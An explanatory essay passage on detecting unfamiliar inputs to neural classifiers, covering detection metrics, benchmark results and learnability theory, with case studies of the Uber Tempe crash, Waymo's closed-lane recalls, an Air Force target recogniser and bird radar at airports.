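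More training data of the same kind can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimated the uncertainty in the last layer of a network that sorted pictures into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added familiar pictures, the range of plausible weights narrowed and the uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar ones. The extra pictures provided evidence about how to tell the three classes apart, but not about pictures of anything else.

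### How researchers score detectors

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

A second measure, FPR95, fixes the threshold, but researchers define it in two ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags. Liu and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. The two figures can differ for the same detector, so comparisons between papers can be misleading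 if the papers use different definitions.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at a fixed threshold. For example, if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 76% will accept about 74% of unfamiliar inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

The number of useful alarms depends on how common strange inputs are, but neither measure does. In the invented radar example, the system handles 2,000 tracks a day, and ten of them (0.5%) are of a new type. A very good detector might catch 95% of the strange tracks and flag 5% of the familiar ones. If its scores followed bell curves, its AUROC would be 99%.

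| | Tracks per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strange | 10 | 9.5 |
| Familiar | 1,990 | 99.5 |
| All | 2,000 | 109 |

About 91% of the alarms are false. In general, if strange inputs make up a share r of the total, and the detector flags a share d of them and a share f of the familiar ones:

share of alarms that are genuine = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Half of the alarms would be genuine only if the detector flagged fewer than one familiar track in 200 while still catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

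Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over thresholds. Two of their tests had the same AUROC, 95%, but different precision-recall areas. The area was 97% in a test on photographs, where 67% of the images were unfamiliar, and 60% in a test on film reviews mixed with product reviews, where 11% of the texts were unfamiliar.

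### What current detectors achieve

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under the same conditions. They separated "far" unfamiliar images, such as textures for a network trained on objects, from "near" ones, which are harder to distinguish from the training categories. The table shows AUROCs for the confidence score, energy, both kinds of distance, and ASH, which changes the network's internal signals and then calculates a score similar to energy.

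| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so an engineer could not safely choose a detector by its score on other people's data. All the methods also had trouble when the familiar test images included blurred or restyled versions of the training categories. For example, a detector should accept a blurry picture of a dog if dogs were in the training data, but the blur makes the picture look unfamiliar.

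Newer networks and detectors score higher on the older tests but still have much room to improve on a harder benchmark from September 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet itself for pictures that belonged to none of its 1,000 categories. The original labellers had sometimes forced such pictures into a category, for example by labelling a Denison barb, a kind of fish, as an electric ray. Annotators examined 2,597 suspicious pictures with the help of AI descriptions and reverse image search, and confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 categories.

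The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of the familiar pictures. Every combination of classifier and detector let through at least 51% of the strange ones. Among classifiers trained or tuned on ImageNet labels, the best combination let through 64.4%, and the best of 21 detectors for the older ResNet-50 let through 80.2%. If the radar's detector also let through 64.4%, it would catch fewer than four of the ten strange tracks each day and raise about 100 false alarms.

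These pictures are unusually difficult, since the people who first labelled them mislabelled every one. More than half show a close relative of a listed category, such as another breed or a similar species. The annotators could not settle on a label for 980 of the candidates even with all their evidence. The best detector for EVA02-L, one of the strongest classifiers tested, missed 3.8 times as large a share of these pictures as it did on NINCO, an earlier benchmark of hand-checked images.

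### When strange pictures look more likely

All of these detectors build on a classifier, which learns only what separates its categories. A generative model learns which inputs are likely, but it can fail badly at detecting unlikely ones, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new images. On average, it gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The averages were 2.39 and 3.46 bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

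Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variances of the two collections.

The most likely outcome can still be a strange one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 60 heads that almost every real run is one of them, and a run of 100 heads would be good reason to suspect a different coin.

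Li and colleagues point out that judging whether an input is unfamiliar requires comparing its likelihood under the training distribution with its likelihood under the alternatives. Engineers rarely have a model of the alternatives. Later researchers found other scores that do separate house numbers from photographs, but some of these are fragile. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), the AUROC of one likelihood-ratio test fell from 94.7% on house numbers at normal brightness to 31.2% when they were 1.8 times as bright. The paper's own method stayed between 80.7% and 96.5% at every brightness tested.

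### What is possible without strange examples

Some of these failures reflect a limit on what any detector can learn from familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as we like to the lowest achievable error, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up later. They proved that no procedure can do this for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

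Detection can be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If a tight flock sometimes returns exactly the same echo as an aircraft, the best way to treat that echo depends on how common such flocks are, and the training data don't contain that information. Detection can also be unlearnable without overlap, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine where the familiar region ends. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results to the AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

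The theorems don't rule out detection in narrower settings. Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened one of the impossibility results but also found more cases in which detection is learnable. In the easiest case to use, a gap of known size separates familiar inputs from strange ones. The detector accepts anything within that distance of a training example and rejects the rest. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all familiar inputs and no strange ones.

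The radar's engineers would have to justify the size of the gap. The starlings are 0.78 away from a typical aircraft when measured by strength, steadiness and speed, so a margin of 0.5 would exclude them. If speed is left out, the distance is only 0.22, and the same margin would let them in.

### The argument over what detectors measure

Li and colleagues think that the usual detectors measure the wrong things. A low confidence score means that the network is unsure which listed category to choose, and a large distance means that the network's internal features for the input are unusual. Neither is the same as the input coming from outside the training distribution.

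Distance-based detection can fail when an unfamiliar class has features similar to those of a familiar one. In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 53.7%. Confidence-based detection has a different problem with photographs that contain several objects. These images are familiar, but the network's confidence is low because more than one label fits. Detectors based on the logits could barely distinguish them from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 60%.

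Training on more categories helps, according to Li and colleagues, but in their tests even a very large network's features did not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained a classifier directly on the features of both kinds of image, an advantage that no real detector has. With features from DINOv2, a network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. Existing detectors did worse because they had no advance information about which of the network's many features would matter. The features that were most useful for detecting one collection of unfamiliar images were often poor for another.

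Another reply is to give the network unfamiliar examples during training. When Liu and colleagues trained their network to give high energy to a large collection of miscellaneous images, the share of unfamiliar test images it mistook for familiar ones fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal detector of this type is equivalent to a classifier trained to tell the familiar images from the miscellaneous ones. That is close to the question Li and colleagues want detectors to address, at least for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the miscellaneous images.

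How well this training works depends on what the unfamiliar inputs resemble. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Training with strange examples can also make a network decline to answer too often. In another of their experiments, this training reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the categories the network was supposed to recognise. For the radar, adding flocks of geese as strange examples might train it to reject very strong echoes, including the airliner's.

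Garov and Chaudhuri defend detectors more generally, arguing that they work reasonably well in practice, possibly because real inputs are easier than the worst cases in the theorems. This is plausible for weather balloons and random noise, but the Fi-ImageNet results suggest that it is much less true of unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble a listed category.

### Unfamiliar radar images that the network gets right

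Detecting unfamiliar inputs, even perfectly, is not the same as detecting errors, as the airliner example shows. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on synthetic aperture radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a network to sort simulated radar images into ten classes, adding heavy noise to the images during training. They studied four copies closely, using a nearest-neighbour detector set to flag about 1% of images like those in training.

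| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar (range over four copies) | Classified correctly (range over four copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real, from similar angles | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |

The detector flagged all the ordinary photographs and random-noise images that the researchers added as a check. On radar images, however, its flags were a poor guide to accuracy. It flagged the noise-free simulations far more often than the real images from similar angles, even though the networks classified the simulations more accurately. If the first copy had abstained on every noise-free simulation that the detector flagged, it would have avoided 16 errors but lost 875 correct answers.

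The flags did carry some information about real images. From the familiar angles, the most accurate of the four copies was right on 91.7% of the accepted images and 77.8% of the flagged ones. Declining to answer on flagged images would therefore have raised its accuracy on the rest, but it would have declined 432 of the 1,345 images, including 336 that it would have classified correctly.

Across all 50 copies, the share of images the detector accepted was significantly correlated with accuracy on only one of the four sets, the real images from similar angles. On the 114 images from the steeper angle, the copy with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. The detector flagged 95.6% of these images, and that copy classified 80.7% of them correctly. Rainey and colleagues say whether such a drop in accuracy is acceptable depends on what the user needs the classifier to do.

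## When the same error is harmless and when it is dangerous

A network can misclassify an unfamiliar input in the same way whether it sorts holiday photographs or helps steer a car. How much harm the error does depends on how people and machines use the network's answer.

Microsoft's image recognition service made a harmless error of this kind in 2018. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, the optics researcher Janelle Shane (2018) reports that she gave it photographs of green hillsides with no animals on them, and it tagged every one with "sheep". The service had probably learned to use grassy hills as a shortcut for recognising sheep, like a network that recognises cows by their pasture. Captioning programs also labelled real sheep as cats when they were indoors, as dogs when they were on leashes and as flowers when they were painted orange.

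The owner of such a photograph can see that the field is empty and delete the tag, and the corrected picture can become a training example. Captioning errors are not always this easy to correct. A blind person can't check a caption against the picture. The "gorillas" label in Google Photos insulted the people it was applied to, and removing the label did not undo the insult.

### What makes an error costly

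The table gives typical features of four uses of a classifier.

| | Photo captions | Airport radar | Driverless car | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a false alarm | Wrong tag | Delay or diversion | Sudden braking | Attack on the wrong object |
| Result of a miss | Missing tag | Possible collision | Possible collision | Enemy weapon survives |
| Time to correct | No deadline | Minutes | Seconds | Minutes to days |
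| Human check | The user | A controller | Often nobody in the car | An analyst, if there is time |
| Reversible | Yes | Until a collision | Until a collision | Until someone fires |
| Copies with the same fault | The whole service | Every radar with that software | The whole fleet | Every unit with that software |
| Who gains by causing it | Hardly anyone | Smugglers, for example | Perhaps a vandal | The enemy |

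The factors in the last two rows affect how many errors occur as well as how much harm each one does. Copies of a network have the same weights, so if one copy misclassifies an input, the others usually will too, whereas different people often misread an unfamiliar scene in different ways. And anyone who profits from an error has a reason to look for inputs that cause it, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use can become common.

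### Setting the threshold by cost

The radar's engineers can allow for unequal costs by changing the probability at which it reports an aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a false alarm costs 1 and a missed aircraft costs 10,000. If *p* is the probability that an echo comes from an aircraft, then:

expected cost of reporting "aircraft" = (1 − p) × 1

expected cost of reporting "bird" = p × 10,000

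The two expected losses are equal when *p* is 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.0001. Above that, reporting an aircraft has the lower expected loss. The table applies this rule to the patched model, which engineers retrained on a single flock.

| Echo | Probability of aircraft | Expected cost of "aircraft" | Expected cost of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical aircraft | 0.917 | 0.08 | 9,170 |
| Typical single bird | 0.083 | 0.92 | 830 |
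| Flock of geese | 0.02 | 0.98 | 200 |
| Large airliner | 0.01 | 0.99 | 95 |

The patch lowered the flock's probability from 0.997 to 0.02, but 0.02 is still about 200 times the threshold, so the radar again reports the geese as an aircraft and the patch has not helped. The low threshold does let the radar correctly report the large airliner, which the patched model would otherwise have classified as a bird.

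The radar now reports typical single birds as aircraft too. If 1,000 of its 2,000 daily tracks are birds, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day, which together do as much harm as missing one aircraft every ten days. This estimate assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, but controllers who see hundreds of false aircraft may start to ignore real ones.

The model is underconfident about typical echoes, so the engineers might reasonably recalibrate it by multiplying all its log-odds by 4. A typical single bird then gets a probability of 0.00007, just below the threshold, and the radar correctly reports a bird. But the airliner now gets a probability of less than one in a hundred million, so the radar reports a bird there too. A cautious threshold helps only when the model assigns more than a negligible probability to the dangerous possibility.

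### Geese that the radar ignores

A radar can mistake geese for aircraft or aircraft for geese. It can also classify geese correctly and then hide them, because its designers regard birds as clutter.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,750 feet, about a minute and a half after take-off, and lost thrust in both engines. The crew landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. *Paradigm Shift (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that the first officer saw the birds only an instant before they filled the windscreen.

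Suppose we rate the harm from ignoring a flock near a departure route at 100 on the scale above, to allow for a small chance of an accident like this one. Correctly classifying the flock as birds and removing it from the screen then rates 100, while reporting it as an aircraft rates 1, because the controller will keep real aircraft away from it. The wrong label is therefore safer than the right one until the engineers add a way to show dangerous birds as a hazard.

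Showing birds usefully on radar is difficult. In 2009, Mark Reis, managing director of Seattle–Tacoma airport, told a congressional hearing about the bird radar the airport had been testing for more than a year. He said it tracked birds accurately but probably produced too much data. Nobody yet knew which tracks a controller or pilot should hear about. Edwin Herricks, who led research on bird radar for the FAA, told Rosenkrans that large birds sometimes vanished from the display when their echoes passed through background clutter. The manufacturer DeTect replied that five US Air Force sites were already using its radars to make decisions in real time. Herricks thought busy civilian airports were too different for a valid comparison.

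### A target recogniser that was confidently wrong

The experimental Air Force system mentioned at the start was right only about 25% of the time under new conditions. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, its developers trained it on data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. The change from one missile to several resembles the radar's change from single birds to a flock.

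The 90% in the title was the system's confidence, not its accuracy in an earlier test. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, found this high confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. A commander who trusted the 90% figure would expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get about 75. Any plan that used it to decide how many answers analysts should check, or when to attack without checking, would be far too optimistic.

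This error had little consequence because it happened in a test. In combat, the consequences could be irreversible, and an enemy would have a reason to arrange missiles in ways that the system had not been trained on. Collecting better examples is also harder than it is for photo captions or driverless cars. The military may have many overhead pictures of a foreign missile but very few from other angles, so developers increasingly rely on artificial images. Simpson gave only rough figures, and his account doesn't show how common such failures are.

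### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

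| Seconds before impact | System's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
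| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg early enough to respond but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its labels for her kept changing, which suggests that she didn't clearly fit any of its categories, but this doesn't prove that people pushing bicycles were rare in its training data.

The labels did so much damage because another part of the software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, then predicted its path afresh. The system treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane to continue along that lane. It therefore kept losing its best evidence of danger, the object's steady movement across the road. Software that kept the earlier positions could have predicted the collision without settling on a label, and Uber changed its system to keep them after the crash.

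The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, and a simple calculation from those limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres.

Uber had also tried to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. By then, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to reduce the force of an impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

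These rules gave great weight to avoiding false alarms and left the operator to prevent misses. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one, according to Fortune (2019).

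Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. But the engineers revised the software because of this crash, so its success on a replay is weak evidence that it would handle the next unusual road user correctly.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had a problem with closed freeway lanes that persisted after at least one repair. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes 13 incidents. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

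Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a closure three days later. In a separate incident, a car went onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic.

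California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. In late November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

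Perception was part of the cause. In its first filing, Waymo blames the cars for giving priority to other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes official wording about the autumn incidents that describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Neither description separates the cars that failed to recognise a closure from those that recognised it and drove in anyway. The difference matters for the repair because training on more pictures of cones won't help a car whose software has already identified them.

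An earlier recall shows how a car can perceive a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop. Another repair may also have failed. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, but most of the violations that prompted a new federal inquiry happened after the change, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

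Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

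Independent evidence also favours Waymo's cars, though less strongly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher.

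Waymo's good average safety record is compatible with its halt to freeway driving. An earlier version of the company's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, so it provided little evidence about freeways. Only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway driving before the halt (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The people most at risk in a closed lane are construction workers, who barely affect an average over city streets.

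### What a clean test record proves

Testing can reveal failures like these before they hurt anyone, but a test without failures proves less than it seems to. If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. So after *n* trials with no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 10,000 radar tracks with no failures give an upper limit of 0.03%. One failure in those tracks would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

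The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the 10,000 tracks include no flocks, they provide no evidence about flocks, and a few flocks don't help much. Suppose that ten of the tracks are flocks and the radar classifies all ten correctly. The engineers can then be 95% confident only that it misclassifies fewer than about 26% of flocks. (The 3/*n* rule gives 30%, because it is less exact for so few trials.)

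Trials of many copies may also not be independent. When seven Waymo cars drive into lane closures in one region on one day, we learn less than we would from seven failures in different places. A thousand successful trips past the same well-marked closure are weak evidence that the cars will handle a badly marked one. Strictly, the count also starts again after every software update, because the updated system may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Engineers can argue that most of the evidence still applies after a small update, but this is harder to argue for a retrained network, in which every weight may have changed.

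Testing alone is not a practical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. For large airliners, American and European regulators expect a system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

### What aviation regulators ask for

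Aviation regulators want test results, but also evidence about how engineers built a system and how it behaves when a part fails. Engineers can trace each piece of conventional code to a written requirement. They can't do this for a trained network, because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "classify flocks as birds".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in its 2024 guidance on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the learned part will operate, and to show that their data cover them. It also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions and alert users when they don't. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance based on this work.

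The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan for developing methods, not a finished standard. It distinguishes networks that engineers train and then freeze from systems that keep learning in use. Learning systems are harder to assure because they may have changed since they passed their tests. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience.

For the radar, the defined conditions might be a strength between 0 and 1.2, with similar limits for steadiness and speed. A monitor that checks these limits would share the weaknesses of the distance-based detector. It would flag the airliner along with the geese, and it would miss the starlings.

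An alert is useful only if something else can take over from the network. Airliners carry transponders, radios that respond to radar by transmitting an identity code and altitude, so a controller can still see an airliner that the network has classified as a bird. If the failures are independent, and the network misses one aircraft in 1,000 while the transponder system fails for one in 10,000, both will fail for one in ten million. A small aircraft without a transponder would not have this backup.

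The Tempe crash shows how each of these safeguards can fail. Uber's operating conditions limited its software to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within those limits because they covered the road and the weather but not who might be crossing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, and Uber later restored it.

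That left the operator, whose reliability depended partly on how reliable the software was. A person who watches a system drive well for hours tends to stop watching closely, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A human backup can therefore get worse as the system improves, so engineers can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent.

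Limiting the conditions a system operates in is often the quickest safeguard. Waymo did this when it stopped driving on freeways, and it didn't need to know what caused the errors first.

### Compared with what?

People fail on unfamiliar inputs too. Radar operators spent years puzzling over flocks of birds, and the operator in Tempe was herself the safeguard against software errors. So it would be unfair to compare a classifier with an attentive expert if the realistic alternative is a tired driver, an overworked analyst or nobody at all. Keeping a flawed system out of use can also cause harm. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers on the same streets would have had hundreds more injury crashes than its cars did.

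The realistic alternative to a neural network depends on the task. Without one, the photographs of hillsides would probably have no tags, since few people would write their own. For the airport, the alternative is a radar with hand-written rules, which large flocks have also overloaded. In military targeting, it may be a slower decision by an analyst who can ask for another picture.

People also have some advantages that can be lost in an average. They can often tell that a scene is strange before they know what it is, as the meteorologists in Minnesota did with the ducks. Rivers points out that human drivers reliably do some things that Waymo's cars have had trouble doing, such as stopping when a police officer tells them to.

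It is therefore fairer to compare human drivers and driverless cars separately in each set of conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in a closed freeway lane, and that a driverless fleet has 18 over the same distance, ten of them in closed lanes. The fleet is much safer overall, but if people drove the trips that involve closed lanes and the fleet drove the rest, the total would fall from 18 to nine. Regulators who expect a pattern like this have good reason to allow the fleet on city streets while keeping it off freeways, as California has done.
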